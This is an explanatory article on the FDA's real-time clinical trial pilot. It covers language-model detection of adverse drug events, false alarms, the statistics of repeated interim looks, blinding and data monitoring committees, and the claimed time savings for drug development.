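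The models had particular trouble identifying what the doctor thought had caused a symptom. If a patient on immunotherapy has diarrhoea, for example, the model has to identify whether the doctor blames the drug, an infection or something else. Whether this matters for the FDA's feed depends on the secret criteria. The model only has to find fevers if the agency wants to know about every fever, but if the agency wants only reactions to the drug, the task is closer to the one Bejan and colleagues set.

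Finding a mention of a drug reaction is generally easier than deciding what caused it. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review covering 26 studies of clinical notes, cites a GPT-4 system with an F1 score of 0.921 at identifying the names of drug reactions.

Bejan and colleagues' results are an imperfect guide to what Paradigm could achieve. The newest model they tested, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, and current models may do much better. But some of the material was easier than ordinary hospital notes. The Roche documents were summaries that the sponsor's doctors and scientists had written from trial data. The 70 UCSF patients had all been hospitalized definitely or probably because of an immune side effect, so there were many real cases to find.

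A human reviewer can catch some of the mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework for Identification of Cutaneous Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2026) tested this on skin reactions to immunotherapy. Reviewers using a language model had an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for reviewers without one, and took about half as long. They also agreed with each other more, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.82 rather than 0.50. The ordinary method, in which people read the notes on their own, also produced many mistakes.

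Some of the high scores in this field come from very few cases. *Automated Extraction of Fluoropyrimidine Treatment and Treatment-Related Toxicities from Clinical Notes* (2025) tested ways to find side effects of a common group of chemotherapy drugs, using test sets of 8 to 25 cases. A large language model given examples of the task matched the experts, but with 8 cases, a single miss lowers sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. Two older statistical methods had average F1 scores of 0.937, compared with 0.858 for hand-written rules and 0.839 for BERT, an early language model. For a narrow list of known side effects, a simpler method may be good enough.

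All these studies looked for side effects, so they do not show how reliably a model can tell from a scan report that a tumour has shrunk.

### An illustrative example: 1,000 notes

Suppose a model checks 1,000 notes, 20 of which describe a serious event. The model's sensitivity is 90%, and its specificity, the share of notes without an event that it does not flag, is 97%. These numbers are invented and do not describe Paradigm's system.

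| | Serious event | No serious event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the note | 18 | About 29 | About 47 |
| Model does not flag it | 2 | About 951 | About 953 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model finds 18 of the 20 events (90%) and correctly leaves 97% of the notes without an event unflagged, but only 38% of its flags are correct. There are 49 notes without an event for every note with one, so even a 3% error rate on them produces more false alarms than there are real events. The model's F1 score is 0.53, lower than the scores of the GPT models at the two hospitals.

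A person could reject the false alarms by reading the 47 flagged notes instead of all 1,000, but would not find the two missed events, which are in the 953 unread notes. Doctors usually mention a serious event in more than one note, so the model may still detect it in another. But more notes also produce more false alarms. If a patient with no serious event has 50 notes, and the model's errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that it wrongly flags at least one.

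Real systems have this problem too. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a study in which a model had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but only about 15% of its flags were correct. These figures are consistent with the side effect occurring in roughly one hospital encounter in 90. The review recommends using such flags to decide what a person should check, not as final labels.

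False alarms are much less of a problem when the event is common. More than half of the patients in tarlatamab's earlier studies had cytokine release syndrome. If a model with the same 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity classified each patient once, more than 97% of its flags would be correct. A feed that relies on a language model will therefore probably count a drug's familiar side effects better than it detects a rare and dangerous one, unless someone reviews the flags first.

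### Why the FDA wants signals instead of patient records

The FDA chose signals partly to limit the volume of data. Walsh had complained of too much data, and Litton told Healio that hospitals collect many data points that nobody looks at. Privacy was another reason. Walsh told Reuters that the FDA was not seeking raw patient records, and Paradigm says its platform minimizes the transfer of patient data. Sending less data should also be faster, since there are fewer values to convert and check.

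The disadvantage is that reviewers lose context. They might learn from a signal that a patient had a fever, but not that the patient also had an infection, which could explain it. Reviewers with patient-level data could check the test results and the patient's other medicines themselves, instead of having to ask the sponsor or the hospital. Litton said that researchers can go back to the health record for anything else they need, but someone first has to realise that more information is needed.

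Reviewers also can't tell when the software has missed an event, because they receive nothing, just as they would if no event had occurred. For now, they can catch the mistake in the full data that arrive later. If the FDA eventually makes decisions from signals alone, as Walsh hoped, it will need another way to find missed events.

### What "real time" could mean

Accounts of the feed are hard to reconcile. Healio wrote that FDA reviewers would access health record data in the cloud, which sounds like direct access to raw hospital records, but Walsh said the agency was not seeking such access. Emma Meagher described data going out straight from the source record, which suggests that the signals come from data the sponsor has not yet cleaned. The sponsor may instead check the data and then release them to the FDA during the trial, which would be a more conventional arrangement.

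The published descriptions best fit a system that draws on hospital records but sends the FDA only the resulting signals, before the sponsor has finished cleaning the data. The FDA could show whether this is right by publishing the protocol. Giving the agency access to raw records would raise the greatest privacy concerns. Uncleaned data would produce more false alarms, and reviewers might act on results that later change. If the sponsor had to release the data first, it would control when the FDA saw bad news.

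### The dispute over hospital records and trial databases

The Association of Clinical Research Organizations (ACRO) represents the companies that sponsors hire to run trials. In its June comments to the FDA on the wider pilot, ACRO (2026) complained that the agency sometimes seemed to use "EHR" and "EDC" interchangeably, and asked it to replace "EHR" with "EDC systems."

ACRO's objection is mainly about privacy law. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals share identifiable patient information. ACRO wrote that the FDA is exempt as a regulator, but that its industry partners need a patient's explicit authorisation to access the patient's health record directly. Unlike the trial database, the record may contain years of medical history unrelated to the trial. According to ACRO, the distinction affects how researchers design consent forms and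 govern the data, and how the FDA conducts inspections.

Patients can authorise wider access. In Ghanim and colleagues' study, they gave written consent for researchers to use their source data. TRAVERSE is a more difficult case because its last patients joined by July 2024, and according to Healio, the FDA committed to developing a strategy for real-time trials only in the spring of 2025. The original consent forms probably allowed the FDA to inspect records, as is normal in US drug trials, but are unlikely to have mentioned a live feed through Paradigm. AstraZeneca has not said publicly whether it asked patients to sign a new form.

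ACRO's members also have a commercial interest in the outcome, though that doesn't make its legal point wrong. Contract research organisations earn money from monitoring and data entry, and Paradigm Health wants to reduce both, along with trial costs. Thoelke told Caffrey that people should not have to re-enter data that are already electronic and available to Paradigm. ACRO supports real-time trials in general but wants the FDA to let its members join the pilot directly.

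As an alternative, ACRO proposes leaving the data in the systems that already run the trial and sending alerts and summaries from there. The alerts could flag problems such as late safety reviews, slow enrolment and overdue staff training. The FDA could use them to monitor how well a trial is running, but not to learn that a tumour had shrunk. ACRO also recommends cancer drug safety as a first use for the pilot, so its approach could presumably include medical events once they reach the trial database.

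A feed from the trial database might not be much slower. In Ghanim and colleagues' study, values that staff typed in by hand reached the database a median of 4.7 days after the patient's visit, about three days later than structured data. Other trials may be slower, but at that speed the feed could still deliver many signals "in days", as Paradigm promises.

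## What early looks do to the evidence

When the FDA receives a signal months before a trial ends, its reviewers have to decide whether to act on it. Acting early can protect patients from a harmful drug or get a good one to them sooner. But results from a few patients vary a lot, and anyone who checks them often enough will eventually see a chance difference that looks real.

Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026) raised this problem in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, published on the FDA Law Blog six days after the FDA's announcement. They advise companies on FDA reviews and welcomed the attempt to cut delays. But they asked how the FDA could talk to a sponsor that has to stay blinded, whether reviewers would keep to a trial's analysis plan, how the agency would fit in alongside the data monitoring committee, and what the sponsor's job would then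 be.

### Why repeated looks produce false positives

Suppose a company compares a drug that has no effect with a placebo. Statisticians usually call a difference between the two groups significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If the company analyses the results once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of a false positive. The usual test is two-sided, so half of these false positives favour the drug and half make it look worse than the placebo. Those that favour the drug lead to a type I error, the conclusion that a drug works when it does not.

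If the company analyses the results five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as a difference is significant, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. It is about 19% with 10 looks and 25% with 20. Five separate trials would have a higher chance of at least one false positive than five looks at one trial, 23%, because their results would be independent. Successive looks at one trial share most of their patients, so their results tend to agree. But if the trial continued for ever and the company kept looking, a false positive would eventually be certain.

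Early looks distort the evidence when a company stops a trial at the first significant result. If 100 trials of a useless drug have five looks each, about 14 will show a significant difference at some look, but only 5 will show one at the final look. In the other nine, the difference would have faded if the trial had continued, so a company that stopped early would report a temporary difference as a finding.

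A look is therefore harmless if nobody can draw a conclusion from it or change the trial because of it, but this is hard to guarantee. In its 2006 guidance on data monitoring committees, which is still in force, the FDA warns that a trial may still need protection against type I error even if the committee plans to stop it only for futility, meaning that the drug is unlikely to succeed. The members could find early results so persuasive that they recommend stopping for benefit anyway.

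The opposite mistake, missing a drug that works, is a type II error. A run of bad luck in the first patients can make a good drug look hopeless, and each extra look is another chance to abandon it. Tobolowsky and Valentine were worried about both errors. A live feed makes them harder to control because the number of looks isn't fixed, and each day is a potential look if a reviewer can act on any day.

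### How a trial can look early and keep the error at 5%

Group-sequential designs allow several looks but require stronger evidence at each one. The table gives two standard sets of thresholds for a trial with five looks, named after the statisticians who devised them. A trial can stop for a significant difference only if the p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed) is below the threshold for that look.

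| Look | Share of data collected | No adjustment | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |
| Overall chance of a false positive | | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's method makes it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end with a p-value of 0.03 has failed. The maximum number of patients must also be a little over 20% larger than in a trial with a single analysis to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. The O'Brien-Fleming method raises that maximum by only about 3%, and its final threshold is close to the usual 0.05, but it makes stopping at the first look almost impossible.

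Both methods originally assumed that statisticians would fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Alpha-spending is more flexible. It treats the 5% as a budget, and before the trial the statisticians choose a formula for how much of it they can have used by any point. The simplest formula is

α(t) = 0.05 × t

where t is the share of the planned data collected so far, from 0 to 1. A first look at 30% of the data can use 1.5 percentage points of the budget. A second look at 70% can use another 2 points, which leaves 1.5 for the final analysis. The statisticians then calculate the threshold for each look, taking into account that it includes the earlier patients. A formula that imitates O'Brien-Fleming uses only about 0.3 points in the first half of the trial. The dates of the looks can change, as long as nobody chooses them because the results are going well or badly.

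A real-time trial could use such a budget, and fast data might even help. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, has drafted a guideline on trials that change course according to interim results. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) lists slow data as one reason not to use these designs. Patients' results also keep coming in while staff clean the data for an interim analysis, and if the estimated benefit has changed by the time the trial closes, the sponsor has to explain why. Faster transfer could shorten the delay before the analysis, but not the time spent cleaning the data.

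Boundaries control how often a useless drug passes, but they don't correct the estimated benefit. When a trial stops early for benefit, chance has usually pushed the estimate up. To stop at the first of five looks under O'Brien-Fleming thresholds, a trial must observe an effect five times as large as the smallest that would be significant at the last look. Few drugs are that good, so most trials that stopped there would overestimate the benefit. ICH therefore wants sponsors to use estimates that correct for early stopping. It also wants interim analyses to come late enough for the trial to collect adequate safety data.

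### What Bayesian monitoring does differently

The methods above estimate how often chance would produce the observed result if the drug did nothing. Bayesian methods calculate the probability that the drug works, given the data and a starting estimate called the prior. The number of earlier looks does not enter the calculation, so two teams with the same prior and data get the same answer, even if one checked every day and the other only once.

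Frequent looks can still mislead a Bayesian team. Suppose its prior treats all effects as equally likely, and it stops when either the probability that the drug is better than the placebo or the probability that it is worse passes 97.5%. In a typical large trial this rule is the same as the unadjusted 5% test, so five looks at a useless drug again lead to a false conclusion about 14% of the time. The team can reduce this risk by raising the threshold or by choosing a sceptical prior, which assumes that large effects are rare and so gives less weight to a large early effect.

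ICH wants Bayesian trials to follow the same principles as other trials, including a limit on false positives. Tobolowsky and Valentine listed the FDA's recent encouragement of Bayesian statistics among the promising ways to speed up drug development, so they object to uncontrolled looks at the data, not to every method of learning during a trial.

### Safety signals in a handful of patients

Early safety results have the same problem in a more extreme form, because the numbers are so small. Suppose that a drug causes a serious toxicity in 20% of patients, and that doctors consider this acceptable for the disease. The chance that at least three of the first six patients have it is

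1 − 0.8⁶ − (6 × 0.2 × 0.8⁵) − (15 × 0.2² × 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.099

or about 10%. In one trial out of ten, then, the toxicity appears to affect at least half of the patients, although the true rate is one in five. With 60 patients instead of six, the chance of seeing a rate of at least 50% would be less than one in a million.

Earlier looks add false alarms here too. If the doctors also check after the third patient and treat two cases among those three patients as an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm rises from 10% to 15%. An FDA reviewer who followed ten such trials and checked each once, after the sixth patient, would have a 65% chance of seeing at least one alarm about a drug with an acceptable rate.

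A stricter rule would miss real dangers. If the true rate is 50%, fewer than three of the first six patients will have the toxicity about a third of the time, so even a rule that raises an alarm at three cases would often miss it.

Bayesian methods can help by using what is already known. Suppose the doctors want to stop if the true rate of a toxicity is above 30%, and three of the first six patients have it. With a prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the probability that the true rate is above 30% is 87%. If earlier trials suggested a rate of about 20%, and the statisticians give that evidence the weight of ten patients, the probability is 52%. The prior makes a large difference with so few patients, so the FDA and the sponsor would need to agree on it before the first result arrives.

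According to Schell, critics of the real-time trials fear pressure to react to immature signals. Some overreaction to safety signals may be acceptable. The FDA generally asks for less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, because a mistaken pause wastes time and money while a mistaken decision to continue can injure patients. The agency makes an exception when the drug also seems to be working, in which case a committee may want a more precise estimate of the harm before it gives up on the treatment.

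The number of cases needed to suspect a drug also depends on the event. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft meant to replace the 2006 guidance, contrasts Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, with heart attacks in older patients. A live feed can quickly deliver a single case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, which may be enough to suspect the drug. It can't do much to speed up a comparison of heart attack rates between groups, because enough patients must first have had time to have heart attacks.

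The significance of early side effects from Amgen's drug depends on their background rate. If severe cytokine release syndrome affects about 2% of patients in STREAM-SCLC, as it does in extensive-stage disease, the chance of at least one severe case among the first six patients is 11%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.6%. One case would therefore be weak evidence that the drug is more dangerous in limited-stage disease, while two would be a good reason to pause. Mild cases are much more common, so four out of six would be unremarkable.

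Doctors who run early trials have long made decisions on numbers like these. In 3+3, a common dose-finding method, they treat three patients and move to a higher dose if none has a serious toxicity. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose and go higher only if none of them does. They move up 71% of the time when the true toxicity rate is 20%, and 17% of the time when it is 50%. The rule makes many mistakes, but under it someone must review each small group before the next patients receive more of the drug. For short trials in which a committee's oversight is critical, the FDA suggests in its draft that sponsors could pause before each dose increase so that the committee can catch up.

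For early-phase trials, the best reply to the critics is that continuous review is already normal and the live feed adds another reviewer.

### Warning a sponsor that has to stay blinded

In later trials, the people in charge usually must not know which treatment is doing better. Under the 2006 guidance, only the data monitoring committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports should see results by treatment group. The 2024 draft keeps this approach but, according to the FDA's website, is not yet in effect. In its own draft, ICH strongly recommends that the committee and an independent statistical group have "sole access" to unblinded interim results. On a plain reading, this would exclude FDA reviewers as well as the sponsor.

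Interim results are kept secret partly because people who know them can reveal them unintentionally. The FDA warns that even one informed employee might do so through a facial expression or body language. If patients and doctors hear that a drug is doing badly, patients may drop out or doctors may stop enrolling new ones, and the trial may never produce a reliable answer.

Knowing the results also makes it harder for a sponsor to manage the trial. Suppose another company's study gives the sponsor a good scientific reason to change an endpoint. If the sponsor has seen its own interim results, outsiders can't tell whether it made the change for that reason or because the new endpoint favours its drug. Statisticians can't measure or remove this bias afterwards.

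Tobolowsky and Valentine asked how the FDA could discuss a signal with a sponsor in this position. Almost anything the agency says could reveal something. If it asks for extra liver tests, the sponsor learns that there may be a liver problem. Similarly, ICH notes that someone who knows the rule for enlarging a trial can work out the interim effect from the new number of patients. Even silence could be informative if the sponsor expects the FDA to call about bad news.

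Some signals would unblind patients without any comment from the FDA. If Amgen's placebo-controlled Phase 3 trial, DeLLphi-306, had a live feed, a fever within a day of the first infusion would strongly suggest that the patient had received tarlatamab. A sponsor that saw reports of these fevers as they occurred could guess many of the treatment assignments and compare how the two groups were doing.

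Existing practice suggests some ways around this. The FDA could take its concerns to the committee, which already knows the results. In its 2024 draft, the FDA says it may ask a sponsor to arrange a meeting with the committee when the FDA has important safety information from another trial of the same drug, or of a related product from the same company. It would have to extend this to concerns from the trial's own live data. The FDA could also limit itself to a few agreed messages. In 2006, it advised sponsors who insist on seeing interim results to put their questions in writing, preferably as yes-or-no questions, and to share the answers only with people who need them.

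None of this has been necessary so far in TRAVERSE, which is unblinded. ACRO proposed that the wider pilot start with safety monitoring in cancer trials, partly because this would show whether the system can preserve blinding.

### Whether reviewers would keep to the analysis plan

A statistical analysis plan fixes the endpoints and calculations before anyone sees the results. Without one, an analyst can try many endpoints, time points and groups of patients until something looks significant. Tobolowsky and Valentine pointed out that FDA staff often run their own unplanned analyses after a trial ends, and asked what would stop them from doing so during the trial.

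The guidance on interim analyses is for sponsors and does not limit what an FDA reviewer can calculate. ICH expects a sponsor to specify the number and timing of interim analyses, the statistical methods and the rule for any change to the trial. The FDA usually asks to see the monitoring plan before interim monitoring starts, and discourages unplanned changes by people who may have seen unblinded results.

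The FDA's decision to agree on signals in advance provides some protection, because a reviewer who receives only counts of the agreed events can't search hundreds of variables for a pattern. In this respect, the feed is safer than a full set of patient records.

The FDA and a sponsor could agree on what data to send, and define a complete response in detail, without settling how many responses, in how many patients, would justify moving to the next phase. A reviewer could then choose the threshold after seeing the results, and also choose the day to make the decision. Repeated looks do the most damage in this situation, which is close to Jeremy Walsh's idea of moving a drug from Phase 1 to Phase 2 on signals alone.

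The obvious remedy is for the FDA to write its own plan for each trial, stating when it will look at the data, what result would lead to a decision and what that decision would be. If such a plan exists for either trial, it is not public. For the wider pilot, ACRO wants a record of the evidence, any AI output, the human reviewer's assessment and the reasoning behind each decision to continue or stop development, made at the time of the decision. It also suggested that the pilot test ways for a third party to validate the signals when the FDA makes a decision before a trial ends. Otherwise, ACRO argued, people may mistake a faster decision for a better one.

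Reviewers can still use an unplanned analysis to form a question for the next trial, but using it to decide what happens to the current trial is a problem.

### The FDA beside the data monitoring committee

Tobolowsky and Valentine also thought that a live feed would put the FDA in a role similar to the data monitoring committee's. The roles do overlap, but the committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides. The FDA wrote in 2006 that when a committee recommends ending a trial, the agency "will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor which decision to make." But if a signal alarmed the agency, it could stop the trial by imposing a clinical hold, even if the committee wanted to continue.

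The committee might well be the better judge, because it sees benefits and harms together. A serious side effect can be acceptable in a drug that is saving lives, but not in one that does nothing. An FDA Law Blog article on the 2024 draft noted that a committee's overall view of safety and efficacy may allow a sponsor to continue a trial it might otherwise have ended. An FDA reviewer who received only safety signals, or results for all patients combined, could not weigh benefits against harms.

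Independence is another difficulty. Under the 2006 guidance, a committee's independence depends partly on its members' ties to the people sponsoring, running and regulating the trial. The FDA will eventually have to decide whether the trial proves that the drug works. If its reviewers had already pushed the sponsor to change the dose or keep going, they would be judging a trial they had helped to shape.

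Currently, FDA representatives may attend the open part of a committee's meeting, which covers matters such as recruitment and missing data. The members then discuss the results by treatment group in a closed session. A real-time trial could keep this separation by sending the FDA only combined figures, but the agency couldn't tell from them whether heart attacks are more common on the drug than on the placebo. It would still have to rely on the committee for that comparison.

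US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research without patients' consent, although the FDA strongly recommends one when patients are at risk of serious harm or death. PhRMA, drug companies' main US trade group, told the FDA that some of the draft's recommendations on independent teams "may not be necessary for early phase trials", according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. In a trial without a committee, the FDA's live view would duplicate less and might be more useful.

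### When the FDA knows more than the sponsor

The last objection is about responsibility. Tobolowsky and Valentine asked what the sponsor's role is if hospitals or contractors send data straight to the FDA, and what duties the sponsor has when the agency is better informed than it is.

The sponsor's formal duties stay the same. It has to monitor its trial, and under the international guideline on good clinical practice it remains ultimately responsible for tasks it hands to a contractor such as Paradigm. If it learns of an immediate danger to patients, it should act as quickly as possible, without waiting for the FDA to give an opinion on the signal or approve a change to the protocol.

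ICH is also adapting good clinical practice to trials that draw on ordinary care. In June 2026, it adopted an annex that covers trials with pragmatic elements and real-world data, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*. Amgen has said it aims to embed its STREAM-SCLC trial in routine care, which is a similar approach.

For now, the sponsor probably knows at least as much about its trial as the FDA does, because Paradigm sends each signal to both at the same time and the sponsor also has the trial database. ACRO wants that to continue, with the sponsor responsible for medical oversight and for interpreting safety signals in context. A signal from Paradigm could arguably start the seven-day period for reporting a fatal or life-threatening reaction before anyone at the hospital has confirmed the event. The FDA has not said whether its own copy of the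 signal would count as the report.

The FDA could know more than a sponsor in two situations. The first is a blinded trial in which the agency receives the treatment codes and the sponsor does not. The second would arise if many companies ran real-time trials. If two companies were testing similar drugs and each had a single unexplained case of liver failure, the FDA would see both cases within days, while each company would see only its own. Seeing such cases together could be one of the greatest benefits of a live feed for patients, but the agency would need a way to warn both companies without revealing either one's confidential data.

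### Which objections apply to the two trials

The first year of TRAVERSE was unblinded and had only one group. Early looks through the feed can have little effect on the trial's main result, because nearly all the measurements used for it were complete before the FDA announced the feed.

The randomised part is vulnerable to early looks because it is open-label, so patients and their doctors know who is continuing on acalabrutinib and who has stopped. ICH considers its advice on confidentiality "particularly critical" in open-label trials. It recommends that patients, investigators and the sponsor do not see the running totals for each group, even though they know the individual assignments. If a signal reports a relapse together with the patient's group, AstraZeneca and the FDA could add up the relapses in each group while the trial is still under way.

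That score would be misleading for a long time. If stopping treatment made no difference and the two groups were the same size, one group would have at least seven of the first ten relapses about 34% of the time, and at least eight about 11% of the time. If most of the early relapses happened to be among patients who had stopped, doctors might put others back on the drug, and the trial could no longer show whether stopping is safe. AstraZeneca can avoid this by keeping to its planned yearly comparisons and letting only an independent panel see any earlier totals.

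The main concern with STREAM-SCLC is its small numbers. A false alarm could delay a useful treatment, and false reassurance could expose more patients to a bad dose. Amgen has not announced whether the trial has a comparison group or is blinded, though most Phase 1b cancer trials are open-label. The objection about the analysis plan also applies if the FDA uses the signals to decide whether Amgen can move to the next phase. A larger trial would still have to confirm the benefit before tarlatamab could be marketed for limited-stage disease, but a false positive at this stage could lead patients to join that trial for a drug that doesn't help them.

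The question of responsibility applies to both trials, since it depends on who receives the signals and who has to act on them.

The objections are most serious for randomised, blinded Phase 3 trials, which Makary wanted to include eventually. These trials determine whether a drug reaches the market, and the FDA now asks for only one by default. With five unadjusted looks, a useless drug has about a 7% chance of appearing to work in a single trial. If two such trials had to succeed, the chance would be about 0.5%.

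## How much time real-time reporting could save

Jeremy Walsh told reporters that real-time reporting could save "months, if not years", according to Bloomberg Law, and "20, 30, 40%" of overall clinical trial time, according to Axios. At the same event, Marty Makary said that 45% of the time between a Phase 1 trial and the marketing application was "dead time". The FDA's press release contains none of these figures.

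Real-time reporting can save time only when someone is waiting for data. For much of a drug's development, people are waiting for other things, such as for a hospital to sign a contract or for enough patients to enroll.

### Where the years go

Makary's starting point, that a new drug takes 10 to 12 years to reach the market, is roughly right. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval in 2011–2020. Phase 1 took 2.3 years, Phase 2 took 3.6, Phase 3 took 3.3 and the regulatory process took 1.3. These add up to 10.5 years, so they must include any gaps between trials. IQVIA (2026), which sells data and research services to drug companies, puts the median for clinical development at 10 years in 2025.

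An older HHS study also gives a total of about 10.5 years, but it counts from an earlier stage. Its total includes an average of 31 months for laboratory and animal work and 95 months for the clinical phase.

*Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports a median of 7.2 years from first trial to application for 72 rare-disease drugs. Adagrasib, a lung cancer drug, took only 2.9 years without real-time reporting.

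The table below divides development into smaller steps. The start-up figure comes from HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan to speed up early research in the United States. Drug Store News reported IQVIA's earlier estimate of 17 months per drug programme for the gaps between trials, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) adds three months for 2025. The review time comes from BioSpace's *Amgen, AstraZeneca join FDA effort harnessing cloud for real-time clinical trials* (2026). The figures cover different drugs and some steps happen more than once, so their sum isn't the total development time.

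| Step | Published length | What a live feed could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31 months on average | Nothing |
| Trial start-up | Up to 13 months for contracts and ethics review | Nothing |
| Enrolment | Varies widely; about 7 months in TRAVERSE | Pauses while the sponsor chooses the next dose |
| Treatment and follow-up | In TRAVERSE, about a year to the main endpoint and three more years of follow-up | Little, unless early results end the trial |
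| Data cleaning | No general figure; in the myeloma study, one in five queries took over two weeks | Some of the wait for usable data |
| Gaps between trials | About 17 months per programme, then about 20 in 2025 | Time spent waiting for data or for the FDA |
| FDA review | Normally 10 to 12 months | Perhaps some, if reviewers already know the results |

Enrolment is the biggest opportunity to shorten trials, according to the IQVIA Institute, but sending results to the FDA faster does not speed up enrolment or shorten a year of treatment. A trial might end early if real-time data showed that the drug was failing. That would spare patients a useless treatment and save the company money, but it would not bring the drug to market sooner.

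The clearest gain is in how soon people can use a result. An interviewee in Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) thought real-time review would cut the wait from months to weeks or days.

### The 45% figure

Makary explained the figure in the FDA's podcast *The Power of Real-Time Clinical Trials*, recorded on the day of the announcement. He said dead time means "there's no ongoing clinical trial", and attributed the number only to "a statistic" that officials had seen. No published analysis with this figure is easy to find, so it is unclear which drugs it covered, how it treated overlapping trials, or whether it included drugs that failed.

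Axios defined the dead time slightly differently, as time spent on paperwork and other administrative tasks. But staff do paperwork during trials too, and a gap between trials can include non-administrative work, such as manufacturing more of the drug. Real-time reporting would help with only some of this work.

The best public comparison comes from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. Its analysis drew on the 377 drugs and biologics approved between 2008 and 2018, but excluded those with expedited reviews. *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2021) reports that 82% of programmes had a gap, or "white space", between the end of Phase 2 and the start of the pivotal Phase 3 trials. The gap averaged 17 months in those programmes, and the two phases overlapped in the other 18%. The researchers could not reliably measure the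 gap between Phases 1 and 2.

In the 10.5-year breakdown, a drug spends 9.2 years between the start of Phase 1 and its application. Makary's figure of 45% would be about 50 months of that time. IQVIA estimates that all the gaps in a programme total 17 to 20 months, which would be 15 to 18%. Makary's figure is therefore two and a half to three times IQVIA's estimate.

An estimate based on drugs with slower development can come close to 45%. In the Tufts data, the average gap before Phase 3 was 21.6 months for drugs approved in 2014–2018. If the gap before Phase 2 were equally long, and the company then took another six or seven months to prepare its application, the total would be about 50 months. Someone may have calculated the 45% figure this way, but it would then apply only to programmes with long gaps and no expedited review.

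Makary also said that dead time had grown from 25% to 35% and then 45%, according to Xtalks' *FDA Launches Real-Time Clinical Trials Pilot to Cut Drug Development Timelines* (2026). The Tufts data partly support this, since the average gap was only 12 months in 2008–2013. But IQVIA's more recent estimates fluctuated, peaking at 32 months in 2022, during the pandemic, then falling to 17 months before rising again in 2025.

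If Walsh meant the whole period from Phase 1 to the application, a 20% saving would be about 22 months and a 40% saving about 44. Even 22 months is more than IQVIA's estimate for all the gaps combined. Real-time reporting could plausibly save months, but saving years would also require the FDA and companies to shorten the trials themselves.

### What companies do between trials

The Tufts researchers asked executives why the gaps were so long. One cause was back-and-forth with regulators, which a live feed might reduce. The other causes were mostly internal. Companies gathered the wrong information for their decisions, failed to plan for later needs such as manufacturing, or could not agree on what to do next.

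One company estimated it spent four to five months going back and forth with the FDA over its Phase 3 protocol. If the agency had followed the Phase 2 results from the beginning, the two sides might have settled some of this before Phase 2 ended. But the company would still have to wait for the drug, because Phase 3 patients ideally receive the formulation it intends to sell, and one executive said manufacturing that at scale could take months or even years.

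Walsh told reporters that the FDA could eventually move away from formal meetings with sponsors because real-time data might make them unnecessary. Tobolowsky and Valentine strongly disagree. In their experience, raw data are often misleading, either because of collection errors or because something else that happened to the patients affected the outcome. Companies discover these problems by cleaning the data. They also argue that scientists need the time around an FDA meeting to evaluate results, which are rarely "black and white", especially in rare diseases.

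They describe many cases in which the FDA responded badly to a client's data and changed its position after a discussion. In those cases, a meeting saved time. Faster data alone could cause delays if reviewers form a negative opinion before the company can explain the results.

Tobolowsky and Valentine help companies prepare for these meetings, so they have an interest in keeping them. Several executives in the Tufts interviews thought companies ask regulators for more advice than they need. This supports having fewer or shorter meetings, but Tobolowsky and Valentine's point about discussion would still apply to a difficult result. A live feed could help most if it let companies and regulators meet earlier, with the same data.

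### Continuous trials and seamless designs

The FDA's larger goal is a "continuous" trial, in which one phase runs into the next. Today, when a phase ends, the company analyses the results, decides whether to continue, writes another protocol and opens the next trial at each hospital. In an October 2025 interview, Makary compared this to making college students reapply after every year with a 500-page document about the year before (Comer, 2025, *Makary Talks Faster Drug Reviews, 'Continuous Trials,' DTC Ads*).

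Researchers can already combine trial phases in a seamless design. In a seamless Phase 2/3 trial, a company testing two doses of a drug against a placebo might enrol 150 patients, drop the worse dose under a rule it wrote in advance, and then enrol 300 more in the remaining dose and placebo groups. The trial sites stay open, and nobody has to negotiate a second set of contracts. If the final analysis includes the first 150 patients, statisticians have to adjust it for the earlier choice of dose.

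Real-time reporting changes when the FDA sees a trial's data. A company can use it without a seamless design, which changes the trial's structure, or the other way around. TRAVERSE reports data in real time but is an ordinary Phase 2 trial, and nothing in the announcement allows AstraZeneca to turn it into a Phase 3 trial.

The FDA has not published a design for a continuous trial. On its podcast, Jennifer Litton of MD Anderson described a single study for a drug's entire development, with points at which the sponsor, the researchers and the FDA would decide whether to continue. No new contracts would be needed between those points. This sounds like a seamless trial that covers every phase. The live feed would let the FDA take part in each decision without waiting for a full report, which could help when the next step is too complicated to be decided by a rule written years earlier.

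Most of the time saved would still come from the single protocol and the hospitals that stay open. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA, similarly thought that seamless designs using Bayesian statistics could shorten development more than giving the agency a continuous view of the data (Potter, 2026, *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape*). Tobolowsky and Valentine also list seamless trials among the better ways to save time.

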